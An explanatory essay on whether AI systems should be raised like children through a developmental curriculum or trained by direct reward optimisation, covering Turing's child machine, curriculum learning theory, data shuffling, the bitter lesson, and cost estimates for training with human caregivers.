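# Raising AI like a child or training it by reward: costs, competence and alignment

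## What it would mean to raise an AI, and what the alternative is

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems get most of their abilities by learning, so developers have to decide what a system learns from, in what order, and how to judge its performance. One old proposal is to give the system something like a childhood, with simple lessons first, the sort of experience an infant has, and adults who respond to what it does. A training programme modelled on human childhood in any of these ways is a *developmental curriculum*. The usual alternative is *direct reward optimisation*, in which developers choose a task, write a rule that scores attempts at it, and train the system on that score without first taking it through human-like development.

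Most developers think raising an AI like a child would be a slow and expensive way to give it abilities they can get sooner by other means. Some psychologists and AI researchers disagree. Others care less about ability than about *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims and respect the limits that people intend. A few of them have suggested raising an AI in a loving family.

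### Turing's child machine

The proposal to raise an AI like a child goes back to Turing (1950), who wanted a computer that could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He first considered writing the whole program by hand. He estimated that sixty people, each writing about a thousand digits a day as he did, might finish in fifty years if they discarded nothing. That comes to roughly a billion digits, the most storage he expected the program to need.

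So he split the job into writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped the child's brain resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which would make the program easy to write. As a first approximation, he assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. He also expected the first child machine to be poor. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, alter the design and try again, a process he compared to evolution with an intelligent breeder in charge. Taken literally, that means repeating the education for every new design, which is an early outline of the objection from cost.

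Reward was part of this scheme from the beginning. Turing described a machine in which a punishment signal makes the events just before it unlikely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely to recur. This is close to the modern definition of *reinforcement learning*, in which a system acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Proudfoot's *Child machines* recounts that Turing had already tried this in 1948. He worked by hand through a machine with an incomplete program, in which a "pain" input cancelled tentative entries and a "pleasure" input made them permanent. The machine learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching, and Turing called the outcome disappointing.

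By 1950 Turing thought that rewards and punishments could "at best be a part of the teaching process", because a teacher who uses nothing else can convey no more information than the number of them given. A child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would end up very sore. Turing also wanted "unemotional" channels, above all a language for giving orders. Rewards would teach the machine to obey the language, and most of the rewards would then no longer be needed. He contrasted education with programming by hand, and treated reward as one of the teacher's tools.

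Turing wasn't very concerned about what kind of body the machine had. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. People could start by teaching a machine something abstract like chess, or they could buy it the best sense organs available and teach it English the way they would teach a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He thought they should try both.

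### Five ingredients of an upbringing

An upbringing combines several elements that a developer could adopt separately, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

In *Raising AI* (2014), Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett trained a simple program to find its way across a small grid before moving it to a larger one. This is *curriculum learning*, the practice of presenting examples or tasks in a chosen order, usually from easy to hard. The order need not resemble childhood. Researchers usually test curriculum learning against *random ordering*, which means shuffling the training data.

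Child-like input is a separate matter because it concerns what the learner sees and hears, regardless of the order. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes how Chen Yu, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, fits babies with a headband that tracks their eyes and films whatever they are looking at. A developer could train a model on such recordings without involving a teacher.

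An AI that learns through live interaction again has a teacher. Proudfoot reports that in the 1990s the roboticist Rodney Brooks and his colleagues built Cog, a humanoid torso with cameras and microphones, and that many different people helped train it to reach for objects and play with toys. A robot can also explore with its body, with or without such help. Proudfoot's example of this kind of exploration is Diego-san, a robot toddler that learned to reach for things and move them to its mouth.

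*Innate drives* are the inborn sources of reward and motivation, such as hunger or the wish for approval, that shape what a child learns from experience. *Scientists made robots curious like toddlers* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that a virtual robot learned language twice as fast when researchers at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology gave it curiosity.

Upbringing and training by reward can't be neatly separated, because a learner's own drives can supply reward. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) point out in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that the reward in reinforcement learning can come from outside, as a score for the task, or from inside, as curiosity or a preference for novelty. A curious robot still learns from reward, but nobody has to score each task for it.

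Teaching, too, comes in many kinds. Bieger and colleagues sorted the ways of helping a learner with a new task into nine methods.

| Method | What the tutor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic rewards | Adds points for progress short of the goal | Imaginary points for capturing a chess piece |
| Decomposition | Teaches the parts of a task separately | Practising a puzzle and a route apart, then together |
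| Simplification | Sets an easy version and raises the difficulty | Starting close to the goal |
| Situation selection | Chooses which situations to practise | Going back to the positions the learner gets wrong |
| Teleoperation | Takes over the learner's movements | A tennis instructor moving a pupil's arm |
| Demonstration | Performs the task for the learner to copy | Walking towards the goal one step ahead |
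| Coaching | Gives instructions during the task | Shouting from the touchline |
| Explanation | Gives advice before practice starts | Warning a player not to approach nearby enemies |
| Cooperation | Does the task together with the learner | Predators taking their young on simple hunts |

They tried the first seven on toy problems (a 15-by-15 grid, a six-cell sliding puzzle, and a task that combined a puzzle with a route) and showed cases where each one cut the number of steps the program needed to reach perfect play. They offered these results as illustrations, plotted only the successes, and warned that the naive approach sometimes works better. The results therefore show that tutoring can help a machine learner, but not how often it does.

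### How today's models learn

The same grid program is an example of learning from reward. It keeps a table of numbers that estimate how good each move is in each square. All the numbers start at 0. The *reward function*, the rule that scores what the system did, gives 100 for reaching the goal. After each move, the program shifts that move's number 5 per cent of the way towards what the move turned out to be worth.

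The first time the program reaches the goal, the value of its last move rises from 0 to 5. The second time, the value rises to 5 + 0.05 × (100 − 5) = 9.75, and the third time to about 14.3. Earlier moves gain value from the moves they lead to, reduced by a quarter at each step. On the second trip, the value of the second-to-last move rises from 0 to 0.05 × 0.75 × 5, or about 0.19. The program mostly picks the move with the highest value, so moves that led to the goal become more likely.

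Value spreads backwards from the goal in this way, so every number in the table stays at zero until the program first reaches the goal by chance. A *sparse reward* is one so rare that a beginner almost never receives it. Sparse rewards are the main practical difficulty with training on the target task from scratch.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, mostly don't start there. Their first and longest stage is *pretraining*, in which the model reads an enormous body of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages, describes the resulting model as having a great deal of knowledge but being able to do almost nothing with it on command. *Post-training* then shapes the model's behaviour. Developers show it example answers to imitate. They may also push it towards answers favoured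 by a person or by a second model trained to predict people's preferences. And they apply reinforcement learning, often with a *verifiable reward*, which is computed by an automatic check. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model, the developers compared mathematical answers with the known solution and ran the model's code against tests, giving a reward only if the code passed every test.

The stages depend on each other, as a chess experiment shows. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes models that were first pretrained on up to 54 billion tokens of human games, then trained on puzzles with a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. The training method compares several attempts at the same puzzle. If one attempt in four succeeds, training makes that attempt more likely and the other three less likely. If all four fail, they score the same,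 and the model learns nothing from the puzzle. *What Broke & Why* makes a similar point when it calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source." *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a case in which the same reinforcement-learning recipe greatly improved the reasoning of Qwen models but failed entirely on Llama models. It attributes the difference to the Qwen models' existing habit, to some degree, of checking and correcting themselves, which they had learned from a large amount of worked reasoning late in pretraining.

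Today's leading models learn to predict human text before they are trained by reward. Anthropic says it pretrained Claude Opus 5, its commercial model of July 2026, before post-training and fine-tuning it. Commercial developers give few details, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of its models' training. These models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, then on long documents, and only then post-trained. Even the "RL-Zero" variant, which is trained by reward without first being trained on example answers, starts from the pretrained model.

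Ettinger and colleagues rightly call their sequence a "data curriculum", but it is nothing like a childhood. It includes scientific papers from the first stage, and what comes later depends on what post-training will need. Dupoux and colleagues criticize the "rigid sequences of training recipes" that human experts work out by trial and error for each application. Developers therefore already train in stages, but they have not adopted the human order or most of the other ingredients of a childhood.

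### Four measures of efficiency

A training method can be "slow" or "costly" in at least four ways. It can have low sample efficiency, meaning the system learns little from a given amount of data or experience. It can need a lot of computation, which developers usually count in chip-hours. It can take a long time from start to finish. It can also require many hours of human labour for teaching, grading and preparing lessons.

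A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. Bieger and colleagues noticed this in their own subject, where a program in a virtual world can take thousands of steps a second and no human tutor can keep up. If an untutored program needs a million steps and takes a thousand a second, it finishes in about 17 minutes with nobody watching. If a tutor cuts the requirement to 10,000 steps but can respond only once a second, the program needs 1 per cent of the experience but takes nearly three hours, and the tutor has to be there throughout.

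Children look best on sample efficiency. They hear 2 to 7 million words a year, and fewer than 100 million by the age of 13, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), the report on a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Olmo 3 exceeds even that range. If a token is about three-quarters of an English word, its 5.9 trillion training tokens amount to more than 40,000 times what a child hears by 13.

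The child takes longer, however, needing thirteen years to take in those words, while the larger Olmo 3 model finished pretraining in about 47 days, most of them on 1,024 chips.

Word counts also somewhat overstate how efficiently children learn, because a child has sight, sound and touch to learn from as well, and a brain that evolution prepared. In MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences's *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* (2025), Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, argues that whatever evolution did to prepare infants for learning had very little to do with language. Some of the gap between children and AI may therefore come from inputs that word counts leave out. The gap is still enormous, and investors have noticed. Flapping Airplanes, a laboratory that wants to train AI with less data and computation, raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $6 billion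 (Stanciuc, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, 2026). However, there may be ways to get sample efficiency without imitating childhood.

### The advocates, and the claim they dispute

Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, wants to imitate at least the general shape of childhood by building a machine that "starts like a baby and learns like a child". According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, he argues that a human child is the only system known to grow reliably into full human intelligence from less. His machine would begin with simple built-in models of the world, add to them through interaction, and learn language later. His colleague Laura Schulz emphasizes curiosity and learning from other people.

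In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026), the psychologist Alison Gopnik uses the story of a digital child, among others, to explain what AI still lacks. Her research on how children work out causes connects with reinforcement learning through *empowerment*, an inner reward for gaining control over one's surroundings. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), a study in this line, found that children and adults are sensitive to how controllable things are when they intervene to learn about causes.

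Yann LeCun, who approaches the idea as an engineer, regards large language models as a dead end and left Meta to build "world models", systems that predict how their surroundings will change (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). The design he proposes with Dupoux and Malik combines learning by watching with learning by acting. A controller switches between the two, much as a toddler with a new toy might fiddle with it, watch another child, or listen to an adult. These people all want some of the five ingredients, though not all the same ones, and none of them is asking for a machine to go through thirteen years of school.

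The view they oppose has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that a human-like upbringing may add something, but a developer could get more by using the same data, computation, time and labour on something else. The strong form is that such an upbringing offers no benefit to an AI's abilities or values. One solid benefit would refute the strong form but not the weak one, because the same resources might still achieve more elsewhere.

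People who hold either form also tend to treat three separate claims as one: that ordering the lessons does not help, that imitating human childhood does not help, and that reward alone is enough. If shuffled text trains a model as well as sorted text does, that is evidence against ordering the lessons, but not against giving an AI a body, caregivers or drives. Even if imitating childhood did not help at all, that would not show that reward is enough without first training the model on trillions of words of text.

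## Theoretical arguments for and against a staged education

### A task with 20 steps

The best theoretical reason for teaching in stages is that a hard task can give a beginner nothing to learn from. Suppose a task consists of 20 choices in a row, each between two options, and gives a reward only if all 20 are correct. There are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible sequences, so a learner that guesses whole sequences at random needs about a million attempts on average to get its first reward. Its failures hardly help, because a sequence with 19 correct choices scores zero, the same as a sequence with none. Even a learner that never repeated a failed sequence would need about half a million attempts on average.

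Now suppose a teacher makes the first 19 choices and leaves only the last to the learner. The learner guesses right half the time, so it gets a reward after two attempts on average and remembers what worked. The teacher then makes only 18 choices. The learner guesses at step 19, plays step 20 from memory, and again needs about two attempts. Working back to the first step this way, it masters the task in about 40 attempts. Each extra step adds two attempts for this learner but doubles the number for the one that guesses whole sequences. A 30-step task would therefore take about 60 attempts with the teacher and about a billion by guessing whole sequences.

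Starting next to the goal, one of the kinds of simplification that Bieger and colleagues described, relies on conditions that many tasks don't meet. Someone has to set up the situation just before the final step repeatedly. A chess program can start from any position, but a robot learning to cook would need a person to prepare nearly the whole meal before each attempt. Someone also has to know how to divide the task, and in this example the teacher has to know the first 19 answers. Nobody can place a learner one step from the end of a proof that no one has found. The learner also must not forget step 20 while it practises step 19.

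A more informative reward or a better starting point would also overcome the difficulty. If the reward showed how many choices were correct, the learner could change one choice at a time, keep each change that raised the score, and finish within 21 attempts. If the learner already got each choice right 90 per cent of the time, it would complete the whole sequence in about one attempt out of eight (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Pretraining on human text gives a language model a start of this sort. The example is therefore an argument against training a complete beginner on a rare reward. It gives little support to a childlike education in particular, because its lessons run backwards from the finish, unlike a child's upbringing.

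### A proof about parity

Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, proved a similar result for neural networks. The task can be illustrated with strings of 100 entries, each +1 or −1, in which 20 positions have been secretly picked. The *parity* of a string is +1 if an even number of the entries in those positions are −1, and −1 if the number is odd. The learner sees strings with their parities and has to work out the rule, which could use any of about 5 × 10²⁰ sets of 20 positions.

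Neural networks learn by *gradient descent*. Each training step slightly changes the network's parameters, its internal numbers, in the direction that most reduces its error. This works well when a slightly better guess produces a slightly smaller error. With parity on random strings it does not, because, as Cornacchia and Mossel put it, "all wrong guesses are indistinguishable". Someone who had identified 19 of the 20 positions and had one wrong would still predict the parity correctly only half the time, the same as someone who had identified none.

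Their curriculum starts with strings in which almost every entry is +1. If each entry has a 1 in 40 chance of being −1, about a fifth of the strings contain exactly one −1. Each of those strings shows whether the position of its −1 counts towards the parity, because the parity is −1 if it does and +1 if it doesn't. A network trained only on mostly +1 strings still does badly on ordinary ones, because it hasn't trained on strings with roughly equal numbers of +1 and −1. The second stage of the curriculum therefore uses ordinary random strings.

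Cornacchia and Mossel proved that these two stages are enough for a small network to learn any parity over an even number of positions with a manageable amount of computation. In the better of their two versions, the computation grows roughly as d³k⁸, where d is the length of the string and k is the number of secret positions. Without a curriculum, the computation needed by gradient descent with limited numerical precision has k in the exponent, so each additional position multiplies the work. They also trained an ordinary network on the 20-out-of-100 case. It learned the rule in 16,000 rounds with the curriculum, but without it the network was still doing no better than chance after 25,000.

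The theorem's scope is limited. It assumes that the teacher can ask for correctly labelled strings of any kind, whereas developers usually have a fixed set of data. Strings with only two or three −1s practically never turn up at random, so the network without a curriculum almost never sees the examples that make the curriculum work. The result is therefore as much about choosing helpful examples as about ordering them. The proofs also use starting values and training schedules that Cornacchia and Mossel chose to make the mathematics easier. Finally, parity is hard for gradient descent, but a program that treats the strings as simultaneous equations can solve it quickly.

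Cornacchia and Mossel also constructed tasks, called Hamming mixtures, on which the method fails. In these tasks, one parity rule applies to strings with few +1s, and another rule, which uses different positions, applies to strings with many. A network that starts with the easy strings, those with few +1s, learns a rule that is useless for the rest. They proved that for any curriculum with a fixed number of stages, there is a mixture the network can't learn in a reasonable time. They suspect that a curriculum that changes gradually would succeed, but they haven't proved it.

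### Easy examples as a smoother problem

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, gave a more general argument. A network's error can be pictured as a landscape in which each location is a possible setting of the network's parameters and the height is the error at that setting. Gradient descent moves downhill, so it can get stuck in a shallow dip when there is a much deeper valley elsewhere. Chemists face the same problem when they search for the arrangement of a molecule's atoms, and they sometimes use a *continuation method*. They smooth the landscape until only its broad shape remains, move to the bottom, and then gradually restore the detail.

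Bengio and colleagues suggested that a curriculum works in the same way, with easy examples providing the smooth landscape and hard ones adding the detail. In one of their experiments, a network first learned to recognise squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then all kinds of rectangles, ellipses and triangles. It made fewer errors than a network trained on the full range throughout.

Their formal definition of a curriculum gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how often it appears in training. As training proceeds, no weight may fall, the variety of examples must grow, and every weight must reach 1 by the end. Easy examples therefore stay in training after harder ones are added, as when a pupil who has started long division still does subtraction. The definition excludes a syllabus that drops each topic once the class has finished it.

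Bengio and colleagues presented all this as a hypothesis. Continuation methods aren't guaranteed to find the deepest valley, and the argument doesn't prove that easy examples make the landscape smoother or explain how to tell which examples are easy. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) suggest that easy examples might help for a different reason. The downhill direction may vary less from one easy example to the next, which would make early training steadier. But the mathematics behind this assumes a landscape with a single valley, where a learner can't end up in the wrong one, and they use it only to motivate a measurement.

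### Why developers shuffle

The true gradient is an average over all the training data. Computing it at every step would take far too long, so developers estimate it from a small batch of examples. If they draw the batch at random, the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that the errors from individual batches average out. A batch taken in order from sorted data gives an estimate biased towards whatever kind of example comes next.

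Training a model in stages can make it forget what it learned earlier. Suppose a model is a single number, and half of its training examples are 0 and the other half are 10. The number with the smallest average squared error is 5. If each example moves the number a tenth of the way towards itself, the number fluctuates around 5 when the examples are shuffled. If all the zeros come first, it settles at 0, then climbs almost to 10 as the tens arrive, and the finished model retains almost nothing from the first half of its training. In neural networks this is known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, considers it "totally curable" with a different training algorithm, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Shuffling the examples avoids much of the problem without changing the algorithm.

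Sorting text by difficulty can also sort it by subject. Elgaar and Amiri sorted a large collection of text by simple linguistic measures, such as how common the words were. Sorting by word frequency moved a lot of programming material to the beginning, medical abstracts to the middle and general web pages to the end. The shuffled version kept roughly the same mixture of subjects throughout. Some of the samples at the supposedly difficult end of the sorted version were just lists of keywords.

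LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, accepts that shuffled gradients are right on average but thinks that shuffling throws away something useful. Training on batch A moves the parameters, so the gradient for the next batch, B, comes from a slightly different place in the landscape. To a first approximation,

gradient of B after A ≈ gradient of B − (step size × curvature of B's error × gradient of A).

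The bracketed term depends on which batch came before. If developers reshuffle the data for every pass, these terms point in unrelated directions and cancel out over time. If they repeat the same order in every pass, the terms can add up.

LeDoux tested this on a network that had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 9,973. It always trained on the same 300,000 of the roughly 100 million possible pairs, in one of four orders.

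| Order of the examples | Accuracy on new pairs | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| A designed order, repeated in every pass | 99.5% | 487 |
| One random shuffle, repeated in every pass | 99.5% | 659 |
| A new random shuffle for every pass | 0.30% | 5,000 |
| Sorted by the correct answer | 0.01% | 5,000 |

The last row matches the prediction from the argument for shuffling, since each batch contained only eight or nine neighbouring answers. The third row is surprising because reshuffling for every pass is normal practice. The experiment shows that order alone can determine whether a network learns a task.

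This is weak evidence for a curriculum, though. None of the four orders went from easy to hard, and an arbitrary shuffle did almost as well as the designed order as long as it was the same on every pass. LeDoux points out that remainders are a special case, in which practically any fixed order contains a repeating pattern the network can use. On a smaller version of the task, with more than a quarter of all pairs available for training, reshuffling on every pass also worked and was only modestly slower. In the main experiment, he ran the reshuffled condition from only one random starting point. Developers usually pretrain language models on a single pass through the data, as Elgaar and Amiri note, so there would be no order to repeat.

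LeDoux suspects that children learn from so little language partly because of the order in which they experience things. A child hears about an object, then sees it, then hears about it again. Adding up numbers doesn't test this idea.

### The bitter lesson

Even if stages help, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) gives a reason to doubt that people should design them. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton argued that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. The program that defeated the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Much the same happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Each time, he wrote,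 human knowledge helped at first, then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search and learning on a larger scale.

A training programme based on a theory of how children learn could easily be the next example of Sutton's "bitter lesson". Tenenbaum's plan is especially vulnerable to this objection, because his machine would start with built-in models of the world, and Sutton lists space and objects among the things that developers should not build in. The lesson is harder to apply to a child machine like Turing's, which was supposed to spare people from writing its knowledge by hand. Sutton also wants agents that can "discover like we can", and many developmental psychologists would agree.

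His argument does count against any scheme in which people have to keep writing lessons, because human effort doesn't grow along with computation. The objection mostly doesn't apply to an *automatic curriculum*, in which an algorithm chooses the next task based on the learner's progress. Researchers have used such curricula widely in reinforcement learning.

*The Bitter Lesson* also generalises from historical cases that Sutton chose. He grants that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, but says they do in practice because researchers have limited time and grow attached to one approach. In the Sequoia Capital interview he says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Language models are an awkward case for him because they use enormous amounts of both human knowledge and computation. When Patel raised this in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview, Sutton called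 it an interesting question and predicted that systems that learn from experience will overtake language models. He said language models would then be one more instance of the lesson. People who cite the essay in favour of scaling up language models take the opposite view.

### Whether reward is enough

In 2021, Sutton and three colleagues, including David Silver, who had led DeepMind's work on computer Go, proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities that make up intelligence, including perception, language, social intelligence and even imitation (quoted in the textbook chapter *Chapter 13 Reinforcement Learning*). Their reasoning, which Silver and Sutton (2025) summarise in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, is that a simple goal in a complicated world can require many skills. An animal that only wants food, for example, may still have to find its way around, remember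 where it has eaten before and outwit competitors.

If the hypothesis is true, a designer doesn't have to add language or social understanding separately, but a learner may not acquire them in any reasonable time. Reward is also enough for learning the 20-step task, but only after a million attempts, and a 200-step task would take about 10⁶⁰. Silver and Sutton also note that the environment may contain people and that rewards may come from human feedback. A learner with caregivers who respond to what it does could therefore satisfy the hypothesis, so the hypothesis isn't an argument against an upbringing.

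Patel and Sutton disagree more sharply about imitation. Patel suggested that children begin by copying the people around them and that pretraining does the same job for a language model, because it "gives them the opportunity to get answers right some of the time". Sutton replied that infants wave their hands and move their eyes with no example to follow, and that nobody should base a theory of learning on schooling, which is an exception. Patel then cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on how people in the Arctic learn to hunt seals. The hunter has to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat so that it isn't poisonous. Nobody could work all that out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted the account but called such copying "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning".

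The seal hunt may be a small part of what animals do, but it is much like the 20-step task: it has many steps, and a beginner who gets most of them right still goes hungry. Even if trial and error is the foundation of learning, it can be hopeless for such a task unless someone shows the learner most of the way. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post replying to Silver and Sutton, makes the related objection that a theory built around reward leaves out learning from other people through language. Patel went further in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), arguing that learning to predict text is itself reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, and that it obviously helps models learn from real outcomes later.

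Sutton answers that text prediction has no real goal, so a language model has no standard for what it ought to say. This argument is less convincing once developers add a verifiable reward. He agreed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he thinks mathematics differs from the physical world, where a learner has to discover the consequences of its actions.

Silver and Sutton's own example combines human data with reinforcement learning. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to try doing without human data. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, writes in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company uses reinforcement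 learning with "no pre-training, no human data". If it succeeds, that will be much better evidence for the strong reading of the hypothesis than any argument so far.

### Reward over a lifetime

Silver and Sutton want machines to depend less on human data, but the agents they describe would resemble people in having a single stream of experience that lasts for months or years, in which they act, see what happens and adapt. A health assistant, for instance, could follow someone's sleep and exercise over many months and change its advice as it learned what worked. Today's language models, by contrast, mostly deal with short episodes, such as answering a question, and carry little over from one to the next.

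They also want people to stop judging an agent's actions before seeing their results. If an expert decides whether a cake recipe looks good, the agent can never discover a recipe that the expert underrates. It would learn more from someone who has eaten the cake. The same criticism applies to a human tutor who marks a learner's every move, because the tutor's understanding limits what the learner can achieve.

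People would still guide the agent, but less directly. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network could turn that request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The user would occasionally say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward accordingly. The agent would therefore learn mostly from the measurements. Parents guide toddlers in a fairly similar way. They don't score each movement, but their reactions gradually change what the child tries to do.

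Reward and development are therefore compatible. An agent like this would have a long life, a world to act in and people who respond to it, but no fixed order of lessons or special resemblance to an infant. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton expects people to copy a trained robot and let the copy keep learning, so not every agent would need its own upbringing.

### Childhood as protected exploration

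In *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, Gopnik explains what a childhood might contribute beyond the lessons. Any learner has to divide its time between exploring, which means trying things that may turn out worse, and exploiting what already works. Gopnik argues that evolution dealt with this trade-off by putting exploration first, giving children a protected period of "broad, high-temperature search" through possible solutions and ideas before focused planning.

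Temperature is a setting in many search algorithms. Suppose one option looks worth 10 points and another 9, and the algorithm picks each with a probability proportional to e^(value ÷ temperature). It picks the better-looking option about 52 per cent of the time at a temperature of 10, and 99 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.2. In these terms, growing up corresponds to lowering the temperature. A high-temperature search is also less likely to get stuck on the first solution that looks better than its neighbours, a problem that Bengio and colleagues hoped easy examples would avoid.

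Gopnik cites biological evidence that, across a wide range of species, a longer childhood is associated with more intelligent and flexible adults, and that young brains grow many connections before pruning them. The correlation between childhood length and intelligence fits her theory, but it would also appear if large brains took longer to build.

Even if she is right about children, a machine may be able to get the same benefit without a childhood, a caregiver or an infant's body. Exploring is dangerous for children and doesn't produce food, so adults have to protect and feed them. A program that fails in a simulation loses only some computation. Its developers can start with a high temperature and lower it on a schedule, or run many copies and let some explore while others exploit.

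Sutton doesn't want a separate childhood phase. He and Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder of their company Oak Lab, argue that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent, so an agent will keep encountering things it hasn't learned and must keep learning for as long as it operates. Today's language models are close to the opposite extreme. They go through a long period of training, and Sutton complains that their weights never change afterward.

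The case for a protected period is stronger where there is no good simulation. Javed points out that engineers who train self-driving cars in simulators have to keep correcting the simulators whenever real roads differ from them. To train a drone to steer by echoes in a simulator, as a bat does in the air, experts would first have to work out how to simulate the echoes. Otherwise the drone would have to practise in the real world, and somebody would have to protect it and everyone nearby from its early mistakes.

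## Cost estimates: time, human labour, data and computation

### How live interaction could dominate training time

Human teachers work at human speed, however fast their pupil's hardware is. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, bases an argument about cost on this fact. The argument, which he last revised in January 2026, concerns brain-like AI, a hypothetical kind of system that would learn with algorithms similar to the brain's.

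A computer chip can switch about every half a nanosecond, while Byrnes guesses that most operations in neurons have a precision of about 5 milliseconds, which makes the chip roughly 10 million times faster. The brain does much of its work in parallel, and engineers may be far worse at arranging that. But even if they were 10,000 times worse, an artificial brain would run 1,000 times faster than a human one and could gain 20 years of experience in about a week. This is speculation about machines nobody has built, and Byrnes says the true speed-up could be much lower or higher.

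If training has to include thousands of hours with a human caregiver, those hours will take up most of the schedule because they pass in real time. Developers may also have to repeat the training many times before it works. Byrnes concludes that teams who insisted on raising the AI in a loving family would be at a strong disadvantage against teams who had convinced themselves, rightly or wrongly, that they could do without one.

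The argument fits in a formula:

T = H/k + E/s

Here T is the elapsed time, H is the hours of live human interaction, k is the number of copies taught in parallel, E is all the other experience, and s is the speed-up. Byrnes doesn't say how many thousands of hours he means, so this example assumes 5,000. A parent would reach that by playing with a child for two and three-quarter hours a day for five years. If E is 20 years and s is 1,000, the other experience takes about one week and the live interaction takes about 30, so one copy takes about 31 weeks. With ten copies, T falls to about 4 weeks.

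Even 31 weeks is possible only if caregivers work in shifts around the clock. One person working 40 hours a week would need 125 weeks. Trying 20 designs one after another, with one copy of each, would take nearly 12 years with caregivers, compared with about five months without them.

The result depends heavily on the speed-up, s. For a single copy, the caregiver's hours take longer than its other experience only if s is above about 35. A robot that learns in the physical world has an s of 1, so its 20 years of other experience would take 20 years with or without a caregiver, unless many robots pooled what they learned. The delay is also a competitive disadvantage only if the interaction adds nothing worth waiting for. Thirty-one weeks is more than four times as long as the larger Olmo 3 model's pretraining, but a company might accept the delay for a system clearly more capable or easier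 to trust.

Byrnes thinks a loving family would probably provide suitable experience for an AI that already had human-like social drives. But he doubts that such an upbringing is necessary or practical, and he wants researchers to look for ways to get the same result with less live interaction.

### Ways to use less of a caregiver's time

One way to save time is to merge what parallel copies of an AI learn. Byrnes imagines ten copies talking to ten people for an hour, after which developers combine the changes in all ten copies. He thinks this might teach the AI nearly as much as ten consecutive hours of conversation, especially if the conversations were about different things.

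Evidence from language models offers some support for his remark about different topics. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to use tools, separately varying the number of environments (the simulated settings in which a model acts), the number of tasks, and the number of attempts at each task. On mathematics and code, their fitted curves imply that doubling the environments removes about a quarter of the model's avoidable error, by their measure. Doubling the tasks removes about a sixth, and doubling the attempts removes only about 7 per cent. The tasks were scored automatically and were not conversations with a caregiver, but the results suggest that ten copies would gain little from having the same conversation ten times.

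Teaching ten copies in parallel and merging them saves weeks but no labour, since people still have to supply all 5,000 hours. It may also lose whatever depends on a long shared history between caregiver and pupil, such as building on a mistake the pupil made the day before. If an hour of parallel teaching were worth only half an hour of continuous teaching, ten copies would need about 7 weeks instead of 4.

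Byrnes puts more hope in learning by watching. He cites the anthropologist David Lancy, who concluded that cultures rarely pass on what they know by direct teaching, and he suspects that educated Westerners overrate it. An AI could watch videos of people at high speed, and viewers could label which characters deserve admiration. In the formula, this moves hours from H to E. If recordings replaced 90 per cent of the 5,000 hours, a single copy would finish in about 4 weeks, as quickly as ten copies taught live, and would need a tenth of the live human labour. Developers could also reuse the recordings for the next design.

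But a recorded parent can't answer a question or notice that the learner has misunderstood, and the learner never finds out how people react to what it does. Byrnes accepts that some live interaction would still be needed.

Replacing the human caregiver with an AI teacher would reduce H to zero. Developers already use AI teachers in a narrower role. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes a method in which a student model attempts a problem and a stronger model grades every token of the attempt. McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that a student trained this way reached 70 per cent on a mathematics competition after 1,800 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip), compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning.

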